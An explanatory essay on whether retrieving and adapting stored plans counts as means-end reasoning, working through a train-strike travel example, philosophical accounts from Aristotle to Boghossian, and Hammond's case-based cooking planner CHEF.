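# Whether retrieving and adapting stored plans is a form of means-end reasoning

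## Two ways of arriving at a plan

Means-end reasoning is reasoning from a goal to actions that would bring it about. For example, someone who wants a shelf on the wall sees that the shelf needs brackets and the brackets need screws, and so goes to the hardware shop. Philosophers study this reasoning as a part of practical reason. Artificial intelligence researchers have been writing programs that do something like it since the 1950s, and they call this planning.

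In much everyday planning, people instead adapt a plan they have used before. Someone who has put up shelves remembers how it went and does the same again with longer screws. Case-based planning, a branch of AI that took shape in the 1980s, builds programs that work this way. They store earlier plans, find one that served a similar goal and change it to fit the new one. *CBR in Context* (Leake 1996), an overview of case-based reasoning (CBR), contrasts this approach with the usual picture of a reasoner who chains general rules together from scratch. The approach assumes that similar problems have similar solutions and that the kinds of problem an agent meets tend to recur.

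People and programs can make a plan by recalling an old one and changing it. Whether this is a form of means-end reasoning or a substitute for it depends on what exactly happens to the old plan, and describing that requires a few terms.

### States, actions and plans

*Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024), a textbook on automated planning, gives the standard definitions of states and actions, with a running example of robots that move containers between loading docks. A *state* describes how things are at one moment: where each robot is, what it is carrying and which docks are free. An *action* leads from one state to another. It has *preconditions*, which must be true for the action to be possible, and *effects*, which are what the action makes true or false. For example, a robot can move from dock 1 to dock 2 only if it is at dock 1, a road joins the two docks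 and dock 2 is empty. Afterwards the robot is at dock 2, dock 1 is free and dock 2 is occupied. Anything not listed in the effects stays the same.

γ(*s*, *a*) is the state that results from doing action *a* in state *s*. It is undefined if the preconditions of *a* are false in *s*. A *goal* is a set of conditions, and any state in which they all hold satisfies it. A *plan* is a finite sequence of actions. It solves the problem if each action is possible when it is reached and the state after the last one satisfies the goal.

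The definition does not specify where the plan must come from, so the same test applies whether the plan was derived, guessed or copied from an old notebook. The test is only as good as the description of the actions, and Ghallab and colleagues warn that a planner's model may not match its surroundings perfectly.

### Working backward from a goal

Take a traveller who is at home at half past seven and has to be at the airport by nine. AI has used this errand as an example almost from the start. John McCarthy's *Axioms for the airport problem* (1983), which update a paper of his from 1959, begin with a speaker who is at a desk and wants to be at the airport. (An early critic of the original objected that it might sometimes be cheaper to call a taxi, which will matter shortly.)

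Suppose first that the traveller has never made the trip and has to plan from scratch, which means building a plan out of single actions, using their preconditions and effects, without starting from an earlier plan. One way to do it is backward search. The planner looks for an action that is *relevant* to the goal: it makes at least one of the goal's conditions true, makes none of them false, and does not need any of the others to be false beforehand. That action becomes the last step of the plan. The planner then swaps the goal for the conditions that must hold just before that step. Leaving aside some detail about negative conditions, the rule is

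γ⁻¹(*g*, *a*) = pre(*a*) ∪ (*g* − eff(*a*)),

or in words, the preconditions of the action together with whatever part of the old goal the action does not supply. The planner repeats this until it reaches a set of conditions that are already true.

For the traveller it goes as follows, with clock times written into the conditions. A richer notation for the times would suit a real planner better.

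1. The goal is to be at the airport by 9:00. The 8:10 train arrives at 8:50, so taking it can be the last step. The new goal is to be at the station by 8:10 with a rail ticket, on a day when trains are running.
2. Buying a ticket supplies the ticket. It requires being at the station a few minutes earlier with 12 euros. The new goal is to be at the station by 8:05 with 12 euros, trains running.
3. Walking to the station takes twenty minutes. The new goal is to be at home by 7:45 with 12 euros, trains running.

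On an ordinary morning all of that is true at 7:30, so the search stops. The plan, read forward, is to walk to the station, buy a ticket, and take the 8:10.

The list makes planning look easier than it is, because it shows only the choices that worked out. At every stage several actions may be relevant, and most of them may lead nowhere. A program has to try them, detect dead ends and back up. Exploring possible sequences and comparing where they lead is called *search*, and it is most of the work in planning from scratch. Many of the fastest planners search forward from the present state instead, but the goal still guides the search. Some of the estimates they use to pick promising states come from working backward from the goal's conditions to actions that would achieve them, and then to those actions' preconditions in turn.

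### The train strike

Now suppose the traveller has made the trip many times and has the three-step train plan stored in memory. This morning a strike has stopped the trains, and she has 50 euros in cash. She might do at least four things.

She might carry out the stored plan unchanged, which is *replay*. In the procedure Ghallab and colleagues give for this, the agent observes the current state and takes the next action from the plan. If that action is not possible, the agent stops with a failure; otherwise it performs the action and repeats the process. The traveller walks to the station, buys a 12-euro ticket from a machine that is still selling them despite the strike, and fails on the platform with fifty minutes left. The basic procedure checks only whether the next action is possible. It does not check whether the goal has been achieved unless the programmer adds a line for that. If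 the train ran but arrived late, at half past nine, replay would count as a success.

Leake gives an example of replay in a person. A father walking with his two-year-old asks which way to turn, and the child picks the direction that led to the supermarket the day before, explaining, "I have a memory: Buy donut." Nothing in the story suggests that the child considered whether they were walking to buy a donut this time.

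A traveller who replays a stored plan can first check whether its starting conditions hold. The backward rule works on a finished plan as well as on one under construction, and applying it to all three steps of the train plan gives the full list of what the plan needs at the outset. One item on the list is that trains are running. If the traveller checks the list at 7:30, she learns before leaving home that the old plan will fail, though she still has no new one.

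*Substitution* swaps one element of the stored plan for a similar one. Like a train, a bus is public, runs to a timetable, takes tickets and goes to the airport. So the traveller replaces "train" with "bus" in the plan, walks to the station, buys a bus ticket and boards the 8:05 from the forecourt. The bus stops in every suburb and reaches the airport at 9:20.

The traveller can carry out the new plan, but it misses the goal. She never asked when the bus arrives. On another route there might have been an express coach, and the same swap would have worked, because things that resemble trains tend to share their effects. This is the first of Leake's two assumptions, and it often holds, but the result depends on which features are compared. Leake reports a growing view among researchers that similarity should mean *useful* similarity, given the reasoner's goal. If the traveller had looked for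 the vehicle most like the train in its arrival time, she would have come close to the next response.

That response is *repair*, which means finding what the failing step was for and supplying another way to achieve it. The train step was in the plan because it put her at the airport by nine. One family of planning programs records this sort of fact explicitly as a *causal link*, which runs from the step that supplies a condition to the step (or the final goal) that needs it. Without the train step, the link has no source and nothing supplies the condition "at the airport by nine", so the traveller looks for another action that would. The bus would not get her there in time, but a taxi from the station rank would, since the drive takes 35 minutes.

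The repair is still not finished, because the taxi has preconditions too. She must be at the rank, which the walk already in the plan achieves, and she must have the 45-euro fare in cash. She has 50 euros, but the stored plan includes buying a 12-euro rail ticket on the way. Ghallab and colleagues call a step like this a *threat*, because it could undo a condition after something has supplied it and before the step that needs it. The ticket was only for the train, so no remaining step needs it, and she drops the purchase. The repaired plan is to walk to the station and take a taxi.

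Finally, she might set the train plan aside and work from the goal again. Several actions would now have the right effect: the taxi from the rank, another taxi ordered to the door, or a lift with the neighbour, who leaves at eight for a job beside the airport. She takes the lift because it costs nothing and involves no walking. Repairing the train plan would not have led her to this option. The repair kept the walk to the station because it was already in the plan and still useful, but that walk would have taken her away from home before the neighbour could pick her up.

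So repair and planning from scratch can draw on the same knowledge of actions and end in different plans. Keeping part of the old plan is sometimes valuable in itself because, as Ghallab and colleagues mention, other agents may be relying on it. If a colleague has arranged to meet the traveller at the station and share the journey, for example, the free lift is less attractive.

The border between the two is also not sharp. Ghallab and colleagues use "repair" more broadly, to mean fixing a plan that has gone wrong while keeping part of it. They describe a simple program that keeps as much of the later part of the plan as possible. It searches for a new beginning that would lead into all the remaining steps. If it finds none, it discards the first of those steps and searches again. Given the train plan on the day of the strike, it would discard the walk, then the ticket, then the train, and,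 with nothing left to keep, plan from scratch.

### What is in dispute

Researchers agree that people and programs reuse plans, but disagree about what to call it and what follows from the name. Kristian Hammond, whose program CHEF (1986) made new recipes by altering old ones, treats planning as a memory task. Roger Schank, one of the founders of case-based reasoning, argued in 2009 that people adapt plans rather than create them, and that the ability to plan is therefore an illusion. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, holds that language models produce plans by a kind of approximate retrieval, and that this is not planning unless the system can establish that the plan is correct.

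Hammond and Schank largely agree about what happens when somebody adapts a plan, but one calls it planning and the other says it shows there is no planning. Their disagreement is therefore partly about the word "planning". It is also about more than the word, because people who deny that a system plans usually mean to warn that it will fail its users or that nobody has good reason to trust it, and these two claims need separate evidence.

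Two people from the same street both reach the airport by taxi at 8:30 on the morning of the strike. One of them repaired the train plan in the way described above. The other remembered taking a taxi during the last strike and did so again. They *performed* equally well but used different *processes*, so watching them arrive would not reveal who had used which. Watching them on a morning when the taxi drivers were also on strike might reveal it, although someone who had lived through enough strikes could also remember what to do then.

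A process that involves less reasoning can also perform better. Leake points out that where the principles of a subject are poorly understood, stored cases can be more accurate than chains of rules, because cases record what really happened. If the 8:10 is scheduled to arrive at 8:50 but never gets in before 9:05, a newcomer who plans flawlessly from the timetable will be late, while a regular passenger will take the 7:40 because it worked last time.

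Plans also differ in *justification*, that is, in whether the person using one has good grounds for expecting it to work. Someone who checks each step's preconditions against the present day can have excellent grounds for using a retrieved plan, while someone who builds a plan from scratch on an out-of-date timetable has poor ones. Leake lists the ability to show users a real earlier case among the practical attractions of case-based systems, separately from their speed and the quality of their solutions. The fact that a plan worked during the last strike is evidence for it, but of a different kind from a chain of preconditions and effects, and it weakens quickly if today differs from that day in a way that affects the taxi.

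In a short essay, Kambhampati describes a process (retrieval), reports that accuracy fell when his group disguised the names in planning problems, and asks who certifies the final answer. The three may well be connected, but a reader cannot identify the process from a poor score alone, or predict a poor score only because no one certifies the answer.

Whether reusing a plan is means-end reasoning is first a question about process, but how far it remains one depends on what reasoning requires. If reasoning to a plan requires some understanding of why the plan should work, then the second taxi passenger, who remembered the taxi without thinking about what it was for, did not quite reason his way to the airport, even though his plan worked.

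## What means-end reasoning requires

Philosophers would disagree about whether the passenger who simply remembered the taxi reasoned about how to get to the airport. Some require much more than others for something to count as reasoning. They also describe different things: how people deliberate, and what it is to have a plan, to infer one thing from another, or to act for a reason. Means-end reasoning involves all four, but one can occur without the others.

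### Working back to something one can do

The oldest account of means-end reasoning, in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, is also the closest to what planning programs do. Aristotle says that people deliberate about means, never about ends. A doctor, for example, takes healing as settled and considers how to bring it about. If several means would work, she considers which is easiest and best. If only one would, she asks how to bring that about in turn, and continues until she reaches something she can do herself. If she meets an impossibility, such as needing money she cannot get, she gives up. Aristotle compares this to the analysis of a geometrical construction, because the last step found in the analysis is the first to be carried out.

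The traveller who worked back from the airport to the train, the ticket and her front door deliberated in this sense. *Pollock on Practical Reasoning* traces the belief-desire model of practical reasoning to the passage. In that model, a wish for some end combines with beliefs about how to attain it.

On Aristotle's account, people deliberate only when they are in doubt, so those who can spell do not deliberate about how to spell a word. People deliberate more about navigation than about gymnastics, because navigators have worked out their art less exactly. Someone with a thoroughly reliable way of getting to the airport therefore does not deliberate about it, and this is not a failure on her part. But for Aristotle, to choose is to decide after deliberating, so an act on the spur of the moment is voluntary but not chosen.

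Aristotle gives a less demanding account in chapter 7 of *De Motu Animalium*, where he asks why thought sometimes leads to movement and sometimes does not. His answer is what philosophers now call the practical syllogism. One premise concerns something good or needed, the other concerns something possible, and the conclusion is an action. In his example, I need a covering and a coat is a covering, so I need a coat. I ought to make what I need, so I make a coat. If making a coat requires B, and B requires A, I begin with A.

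That much resembles the doctor's deliberation, but other examples in the chapter are much simpler. An animal wants to drink, perceives that this is drink, and drinks at once. Aristotle says that the mind does not dwell on obvious premises and that acting on a desire in this way takes the place of inquiry. As *Practical Syllogism in Context* points out, the treatise belongs to psychology and zoology, and its syllogism explains how animals move as well as how people think things through. A thirsty dog therefore fits the practical syllogism but cannot deliberate or choose, since Aristotle denies choice to irrational creatures in the *Ethics*.

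### Plans with gaps in them

Aristotle's deliberator works from an end to an action in one go, but people often decide some things well before others. Bratman (1987) builds a theory of intention on this fact in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. He treats an intention as part of a plan that is usually partial, and he argues that having the plan shapes what the person goes on to think about.

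Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, describe somebody who decides to read a certain book today but has not decided how to get it. Her decision gives her a problem to solve, and she uses means-end reasoning to find possible solutions, such as borrowing the book from the library or buying it. She then rules out options that conflict with her other plans and weighs up the rest. For example, if she intends to spend all her cash at lunch, she cannot also intend to pay cash for the book, but she can still intend to buy it, because she might use a credit card.

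Her plans must be *consistent*, which means roughly that she could carry them all out together if her beliefs were true. They must also be *means-end coherent*, which means that as time passes she has to fill them in with subplans at least as extensive as she believes she needs to carry them out. She can leave the route to the bookshop undecided all morning, but she has to settle it by the time she is ready to leave. If she learns that the bookshop has closed and still intends to read the book, her plan again lacks a way to get it.

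Agents work this way because thinking takes time and the world changes while they think. A person who reconsiders every decision at every piece of news gets little benefit from having decided, but one who never reconsiders will not adjust her plans for a train strike. The right balance depends on the surroundings, so Bratman and colleagues do not set one for all agents. But they hold that a rational agent should leave many of her decisions alone. On this view, a traveller who decided last night to take the 8:10 train, and does not reconsider at breakfast, is reasoning as she should.

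The theory is less specific about where a proposed subplan comes from. The design in the 1988 paper, which several agent programs broadly share, includes a plan library alongside the means-end reasoning component. The library holds recipes, which amount to beliefs about which actions are useful for which effects under which conditions. In the paper, "plan" refers only to what the agent has adopted.

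### Knowing a recipe and having a plan

Martha Pollack, one of the three authors, had already drawn that distinction in more detail in *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* (1986), while working on a practical problem. Suppose a user of a computer mail system wants to keep Tom from reading her mail file, and asks how to set the file's permissions so that only faculty can read it. A helpful system should work out her plan and notice if it is flawed. The plan would fail if Tom were the system manager, for example, because file permissions don't apply to the system manager. Pollack therefore needed a definition of having a plan that allows for mistaken plans.

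In the textbook definition of Ghallab and colleagues, a plan is a sequence of actions. For Pollack it is a state of mind. Someone has a plan to do β by doing certain acts if she

- believes that she can do each act,
- believes that doing them will result in her doing β,
- believes that each act plays a role in the plan,
- intends to do each act,
- intends to do them as a way of doing β, and
- intends each act to play its role.

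One act can contribute to another in two ways. It *generates* the other act if doing the first is enough to do the second. For example, saying "How are you doing?" to a friend in hospital may be asking after her health. It *enables* the other act if it brings about circumstances that act needs, as buying a ticket does for taking a train.

For plans in which every act generates the next, the definition has a compact form. Let *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ be the acts, with *a*ₙ the goal, and leave out the symbols for times and for the agent. The agent has the plan if and only if

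BEL(EXEC(*a*ᵢ)) and INT(*a*ᵢ), for *i* from 1 to *n*;

BEL(GEN(*a*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ₊₁)) and INT(by(*a*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ₊₁)), for *i* from 1 to *n* − 1.

BEL stands for believing, INT for intending, EXEC for being able to do the act and GEN for generation, and "by" forms the complex act of doing the second thing by doing the first. The beliefs alone are the agent's knowledge, or supposed knowledge, of a recipe, and the intentions are her commitment to it. A crime novelist may know several good ways to rob a bank without planning to rob one. Thinking that one ought to do something is not commitment either. *Pollock on Practical Reasoning* gives the example of people who say, without contradicting themselves, that they ought to have their friends to dinner on Saturday but suggest not doing so.

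A collection of acts becomes someone's plan through the connection she believes they have to her goal. That belief need not be true. If I plan to ask Kathy how she feels by ringing the hospital, and she went home yesterday, I still have a plan. But suppose someone says he wants to talk to Kathy and so needs to find out how to stand on his head. Pollack calls this query incoherent, which is worse than mistaken. The speaker may have a reason (Kathy might be hanging upside down in gravity boots), but until we can guess it, we can't work out what his plan would be.

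However, this is an account of what it is to have a plan, regardless of where the plan came from. A person who remembers what she did last year and adopts it again, with the right beliefs and intentions, has a plan just as much as someone who worked one out from scratch.

### Taking one thing to support another

An account of what it takes to arrive at a plan by reasoning has to draw on work about inference, most of which concerns belief. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, examines inference as a psychological transition, for example from one belief to another, whether or not the thinker is justified in making it. In a stock example, someone believes that it rained last night and that if it rained, the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet.

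Paul Boghossian's best-known claim about such transitions is the *Taking Condition*, which Hlobil puts at the centre of his criticism in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*. It says that a thinker who infers something must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of this. Without some such requirement, it is hard to distinguish inferring from having one thought set off another. Suppose our traveller's wish to get to the airport reminds her of a holiday, which reminds her of a song with a taxi in it, so she thinks of a taxi. Her goal has led her to the right means, but by association. If she then sees that a taxi would get her there by nine, and chooses it for that reason, she has inferred something, even though the idea came from the song.

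Nes's *Sense of Natural Meaning in Conscious Inference* collects several proposals that could specify what she must think about the taxi: that the premises are good reasons for the conclusion, that they support it, or that they imply it. Implication seems too strong for plans. The philosopher John Pollock (not Martha Pollack) observes in *Planning Agents* that people look for plans that are likely to succeed, because nobody ever knows everything that might affect whether a plan works.

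Boghossian defines inferring as *judging* that something is true because one takes something else to support it. Wright (2012) objects that people also infer from suppositions, and even from things they think false, for instance to show that they are false. People often infer from suppositions when they plan. The traveller supposes that she is on the platform at 8:10, concludes that she would need a ticket, and may drop the whole idea a minute later, without ever judging that she will be on the platform. If the Taking Condition is to fit means-end reasoning, it has to apply to such inferences too.

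The more serious objection is a regress that goes back to a dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Suppose the traveller has two premises, that she needs to be at the airport by nine and that only a taxi would get her there by then, and concludes that she should take a taxi. Suppose also that taking these premises to support the conclusion is a further belief. If that belief helps her to reach the conclusion, it looks like a third premise. But then she must take the three premises to support the conclusion, which is a fourth belief, and so on without end. At some point she has to move from premises to conclusion without a further belief that the premises support it. If she can do that eventually, it is not obvious why she could not have done it at once.

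Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder make a related argument about deliberation. People deliberate voluntarily and for reasons. The traveller stops to think about trains because catching the flight matters to her. If people could do things for reasons only through deliberation, whether actual or merely possible, her deliberating would depend on further deliberation, and that on more. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that some processes that are neither deliberate nor voluntary must allow people to think and act for reasons, and that ordinary deliberation depends on these processes. Aristotle had noticed that people who always deliberated would have to go on to infinity. He stops at perception, since people simply see whether this is bread and whether the baker has baked it properly.

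I think the regress rules out only a further premise behind every inference. The thinker may still take the premises to support the conclusion in some other way. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, propose that a rule built into the architecture of the mind can guide the transition, and that this is enough for an implicit sort of taking. Others drop the taking requirement. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* suggests that a person can respond to the justifying force of a reason without judging it to be a reason, though this comes with a controversial view of what reasons are.

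Boghossian has come to recognise cases that are hard to reconcile with his condition. The conclusion about the wet streets often just comes to mind, and the person doesn't seem to take anything to support it, although an adult could form the thought that something does if asked. Boghossian calls this inference 1.5. He gives a lower number, 1.25, to children's inferences, such as that of a boy playing hide-and-seek who notices his friend's bicycle.

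### Four conditions

These accounts contain four separate conditions on means-end reasoning. Take an agent that has a goal *g* and settles on a plan *p*.

*Guidance* requires the process that picks *p* to use the goal *g*, so that the agent settles on *p* partly because *g* is its goal at the time.

*Representation* requires the agent to have, for every step in *p*, a belief or record that the step helps bring about the goal *g*. The weak form requires only this, while the strong form requires the agent to represent *how* the step helps, for example with a causal link from the step to whatever needs the condition the step supplies.

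*Sensitivity* requires that the agent would not have settled on *p* if it had had a different goal that *p* would not serve, or evidence that *p* would fail. The condition refers to evidence rather than facts because the traveller is not at fault for ignoring a strike she could not have known about. Sensitivity is a matter of degree, since an agent may be sensitive to some changes in its goals or evidence but not others.

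*Derivation* requires the agent to infer from its other beliefs, on this occasion, that the means *p* would bring about the end *g*, and not merely to recall that it would.

Some of these conditions can be met without others. An office worker who wants coffee may walk to the corner where the machine stood until yesterday, although she watched it being carried away. Her goal guides her route, but her evidence has no effect on it. A table that paired every goal and situation with a suitable response would be perfectly sensitive without deriving anything. Someone who remembers exactly what each step of a plan is for has representation in the strong form, even if she worked none of it out today.

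| Account | Guidance | Representation | Sensitivity | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle on deliberation | required | required | required | required |
| Aristotle on the practical syllogism | required | perceiving "this is drink" is enough | not discussed | not required |
| Bratman and colleagues on plans | required | required | required, within limits | left open |
| Martha Pollack on having a plan | as an intention | required | not required | not required |
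| Boghossian on inference | only if the goal is a premise | required | not required | required |
| Arpaly and Schroeder on acting for reasons | required | not as a judgement | not discussed | not required |

Some of these entries involve interpretation. Aristotle does not state a condition about what would happen if the facts were different, but a deliberator who compares several means and gives up on impossible ones will reach a different result when the facts differ. Boghossian's entry for sensitivity is "not required" because he wants an account that also covers bad inferences, and a person can stubbornly infer something despite good evidence against it.

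Derivation is the hardest of the four to define. It must allow a reasoner to take some things from memory, or nobody would ever reason about means. Even the traveller who plans from scratch remembers that trains go to the airport. Planning programs also rely on ready-made knowledge. John Pollock complains that in nearly all of them, a human operator has already worked out the results of the actions and written them into the action descriptions, so the program only has to search.

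He wants a planner to reason about consequences as the need arises, as people do. For example, I know I can usually feed my cat by opening a tin, emptying it into a bowl and putting the bowl in front of her. I could work out that this will fail if she is chasing a mouse, unconscious or frightened, but I consider these possibilities only when they seem likely.

So the derivation condition has to let the agent recall some facts about what leads to what and derive the rest. It is not clear where the line should fall. What counts as a single action depends on how finely one describes it, so letting the agent recall what single actions do, while requiring it to work out how they combine, doesn't give a clear line. Taking the train, for example, can be described as one action or as a combination of finding the platform, boarding, sitting down and getting off at the right stop.

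### Trying the conditions out

A spectator at an ice hockey match blinks when the puck hits the glass screen in front of her, though she knows that it cannot reach her. Blinking protects the eyes, which is presumably why people have the reflex, but her blink meets none of the conditions. No goal of hers selected it, and she neither represented it as useful nor worked out that it would be. It also fails the sensitivity condition because, although she would not have blinked if the puck had gone the other way, her blink does not depend on whether blinking would do her any good.

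Habits are harder to classify, because most of them began with a purpose. Suppose a man leaves the kitchen window open every night for years so that his cat can get in, and he is still doing it two months after the cat dies. He remembers why he started opening the window, and he may well have worked out for himself that it would let the cat in. But the goal is gone, so it cannot be guiding him, and he clearly fails the sensitivity condition.

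Nobody watching him in February could have told whether he was opening the window out of habit or for the cat. Removing the goal distinguishes the two, although one lapse does not prove that he was never acting for the cat, since people who reason well are sometimes absent-minded. His habit also differs from the stable plans that Bratman recommends, because a sensible planner ignores minor news but not the news that the plan no longer has a purpose.

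The accounts differ more sharply over someone who follows a recipe without understanding it. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, use the example of Kate, who buys a bicycle that comes in a box with assembly instructions. All she knows about assembling it is where to find the instructions. Martha Pollack assumed in her definition that a planner has a complete recipe, and Grosz and Kraus extend the definition so that Kate counts as having a partial plan. Suppose Kate reads that she should screw in the left pedal anticlockwise, and does so without knowing why.

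Kate meets the guidance condition because she is using the instructions to get a bicycle. She meets the representation condition in its weak form, since she believes that each step contributes something to the finished bicycle but could not say what. Her sensitivity is uneven. If the box turned out to contain a scooter, she would put the instructions down at once, but if a part were missing, she would have trouble telling which steps she could still do and which were now pointless.

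She has derived the plan as a whole, but not every step in it. She has inferred that these are the maker's instructions for this model, that makers' instructions usually work, and that following them will therefore probably give her a bicycle. This is good means-end reasoning, in which the whole set of instructions is the means. But she has not worked out that turning the pedal anticlockwise will keep it in place. Whether a condition is met can therefore differ between a plan and the steps inside it.

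Fluent skill is nearly the reverse. Suppose an experienced cook is making an omelette while talking to a friend, and turns down the heat as the butter begins to brown. Her action is highly sensitive to her goal and the available means. She would have left the heat alone if she had been making brown butter, and she would have moved the pan if the knob had been broken. She can explain all this afterwards, but at the time she did not seem to draw any conclusion, and she certainly did not deliberate.

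One reply is that this is the quick kind of inference that Boghossian labels 1.5. Another is that the movement is intelligent partly because of the cook's past. Goldwasser (2024), in *A Powers Framework for Mental Action*, holds that mental actions such as calculating and remembering show practical intelligence even when they are habitual or skilled, because the person has shaped the dispositions behind them. If this extends from mental actions to cooking, the cook's years of burning butter help make the movement intelligent now. But the same would then apply to the man with the window, who also shaped his disposition, so such a history cannot be enough to make a movement means-end reasoning today.

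An apprentice standing next to the cook sees the butter change colour, works out that it will burn unless the pan cools, concludes that he should turn down the heat, and does so a few seconds too late. If means-end reasoning requires derivation, the apprentice reasoned about means and the cook did not. Aristotle would probably accept this, since the cook was in no doubt about what to do. Arpaly and Schroeder could answer that the cook and the apprentice turned down the heat for the same reason.

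## How a program finds, changes and repairs an old plan

Kristian Hammond's cooking program, CHEF, does several different things to an old plan, and the four conditions apply differently to each. In his Yale doctoral thesis, *Case-based Planning* (1986), Hammond uses CHEF to argue that planning is mostly remembering. He says that a surgeon does not put an operation together from primitive steps, and that nobody who gets into a car to go home works out again how to start it.

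CHEF began with ten recipes, for eight Chinese dishes and two soufflés, and made twenty-one more in response to requests. A request is a set of goals, for example that the dish be a stir-fry and include beef and broccoli. A recipe is a plan whose steps are actions like chopping, marinating and frying.

### Beef and broccoli

When asked for a stir-fry with beef and broccoli, CHEF retrieves a recipe for beef with green beans. At this stage the program chooses a recipe only by matching the goals in the request with the goals under which it has filed its recipes. If no recipe meets all the requested goals, it accepts one that meets similar goals. The green-bean recipe has the right meat and a vegetable. Its steps are to marinate the beef, stir-fry it for one minute, add the beans, stir-fry everything for three minutes and add salt.

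CHEF then replaces the green beans in the ingredient list with broccoli and applies any *critics* for the ingredients involved. A critic is a small rule about one ingredient, for example that shrimp need shelling before they go into the pan. The new recipe gains a step for chopping the broccoli into chunks, and the rest stays the same. Hammond keeps such changes to a minimum because each one may introduce an error. He also says that the part of the program that makes the changes does no causal reasoning, so it cannot predict the errors it introduces.

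Next, a simulator runs the recipe step by step. For each step it checks the preconditions and, if they hold, applies rules that give the effects. Two of these rules matter for the broccoli:

- Meat that stir-fries for more than two minutes gives off liquid in proportion to its weight.
- A crisp vegetable that stir-fries for more than two minutes in a pan with liquid in it becomes soggy.

The beef first cooks alone in the pan for one minute, which is too short for the meat rule to apply. It then cooks with the broccoli for three minutes. In that time, the half pound of beef gives off 4.8 teaspoons of liquid, and the broccoli goes soggy.

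The simulator produces a table of results, which CHEF compares with the goals of the recipe. The table lists the broccoli as soggy, but one of the goals is crisp broccoli, so the recipe has failed. The garlic is also soggy, but this is not a failure, because crisp garlic is not one of the goals.

### Working back from the failure

As it runs, the simulator records which step produced which condition and which conditions each step depended on. CHEF follows these links backward from the failure, using a fixed list of questions. For the broccoli, the questions and answers come to this:

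1. What is the failure? The broccoli is soggy.
2. What should have been true instead? The broccoli should be crisp.
3. Which step was supposed to achieve that? Stir-frying the beef and broccoli together for three minutes.
4. What condition made the step go wrong? There was liquid in the pan.
5. What caused the liquid? Frying the beef, in the same step.
6. Does the liquid serve any goal? No, it is only a side effect.
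7. Does the step that caused it serve any goal? Yes, it cooks the beef.

The last two questions move forward again, from causes to goals. CHEF needs the answers so that its repair doesn't destroy something useful. It can safely remove the liquid, but it can't stop frying the beef unless it finds another way to cook it.

This is reasoning about causes. CHEF then goes back to matching, but what it matches now is the explanation. Its memory holds a number of abstract types of failure, and the answers pick out the one that Hammond labels SIDE-EFFECT:DISABLED-CONDITION:CONCURRENT. In failures of this type, a side effect of one action spoils a condition that another action needs while both are going on. The type comes with three possible repairs:

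- *Split and reform*: divide the step into separate steps, carry them out apart and bring the results together.
- *Alter the plan*: replace the action that has the side effect with one that serves the same goal without it.
- *Adjunct plan*: add an action that runs alongside and removes the side effect as it forms.

None of these strategies mentions food. To apply one, CHEF fills in the details from its explanation and looks for an action that fits. It has no action that would draw off the liquid while the beef fries, so it can't use the adjunct plan and splits the frying step instead. In the repaired recipe, the cook stir-fries the broccoli alone for three minutes, takes it out, stir-fries the beef for three minutes, then puts the broccoli back and stir-fries them together for half a minute. The broccoli now cooks for three minutes in a dry pan, and the half minute with the wet beef is too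 short to make it soggy.

Repairing a plan can come close to planning from scratch, as one of the soufflés shows. CHEF adds pulped strawberries to a vanilla soufflé, and the soufflé falls because the berries add 2.4 teaspoons of liquid. To find an alternative to pulping, CHEF searches a library of actions indexed by their preconditions and effects. It looks for an action that would make the dish taste of berries without adding liquid, and finds one that uses strawberry preserves. A backward-searching planner looks for relevant actions in much the same way. CHEF generates four possible repairs and chooses an extra egg white because, under one of its rules, adding more of an existing ingredient is preferable to adding a new one.

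Hammond accepts that such a planner needs a strong causal model of its domain. He criticises PANDORA, an earlier planner by Robert Wilensky, for making too little use of causes. When PANDORA simulates fetching a newspaper in the rain, it detects a conflict with the goal of staying dry, but it does not pass on that the rain is the cause, so it cannot identify which part of the plan to change. This emphasis on causes is in some tension with the abstract of Hammond's *CHEF* (1986), which describes a planner that relies on its memories "instead of a base of rules". The program relies on both, and it needs the rules most when a plan built from memory fails.

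### Chicken and snow peas

CHEF files the repaired recipe under both the goals it satisfies and the problem it avoids. The goals alone would not distinguish it from the soggy version, which had the same goals. CHEF has to record the problem when it makes the repair, because it could not work out the problem later from the finished recipe, which contains no mention of sogginess.

CHEF must also recognize when the problem is likely to recur, because requests for a stir-fry don't specify that it should not be soggy. It uses its explanation of the failure to identify which features of the request caused it. The simulator's rules apply to meat and crisp vegetables in general, so CHEF stores the warning for that combination, not just for beef and broccoli. It can do this after a single failure. It ignores the garlic, which was also in the pan but played no part in the explanation.

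In *Learning to Anticipate and Avoid Planning Problems Through the Explanation of Failures* (1986), Hammond calls this approach "anticipate and avoid" and contrasts it with the "create and debug" approach of earlier planners. Suppose a planner files its plans only under goals such as fetching the newspaper. Rain is not a goal, so on every wet morning the planner retrieves a plan that doesn't include an umbrella, discovers that it would get wet and repairs the plan again.

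Now someone asks CHEF for a stir-fry with chicken and snow peas. Chicken is a meat and snow peas are crisp vegetables, so the warning applies, and CHEF adds the goal of avoiding this type of failure to the goals in the request. Then it searches its memory, which includes two stir-fried chicken recipes, one with peanuts and one with ginger. CHEF instead retrieves the beef and broccoli recipe, which contains neither chicken nor snow peas, because that recipe avoids the failure.

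The new goal outweighs the shared ingredient because CHEF ranks goals by how hard they would be to add to an existing recipe. Swapping one meat for another is easy, whereas rearranging the cooking so that the vegetables stay crisp took a diagnosis and a repair. In Hammond's example from architecture, a client wants a five-storey building of steel and glass, and the architect has old plans for a two-storey steel and glass building and a five-storey brick one. The two-storey plan is the better match because adding floors is easier than changing the materials. This is the *useful* similarity that Leake recommends, and it means that CHEF's goals affect which recipe it retrieves, before it changes anything.

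CHEF then substitutes chicken for beef and snow peas for broccoli, and a critic for chicken adds a step for boning it. The finished recipe keeps the separate frying, and the snow peas come out crisp. It also includes a step for chopping the snow peas into chunks. That step was needed only for the broccoli, but CHEF has no critic for snow peas that would remove it.

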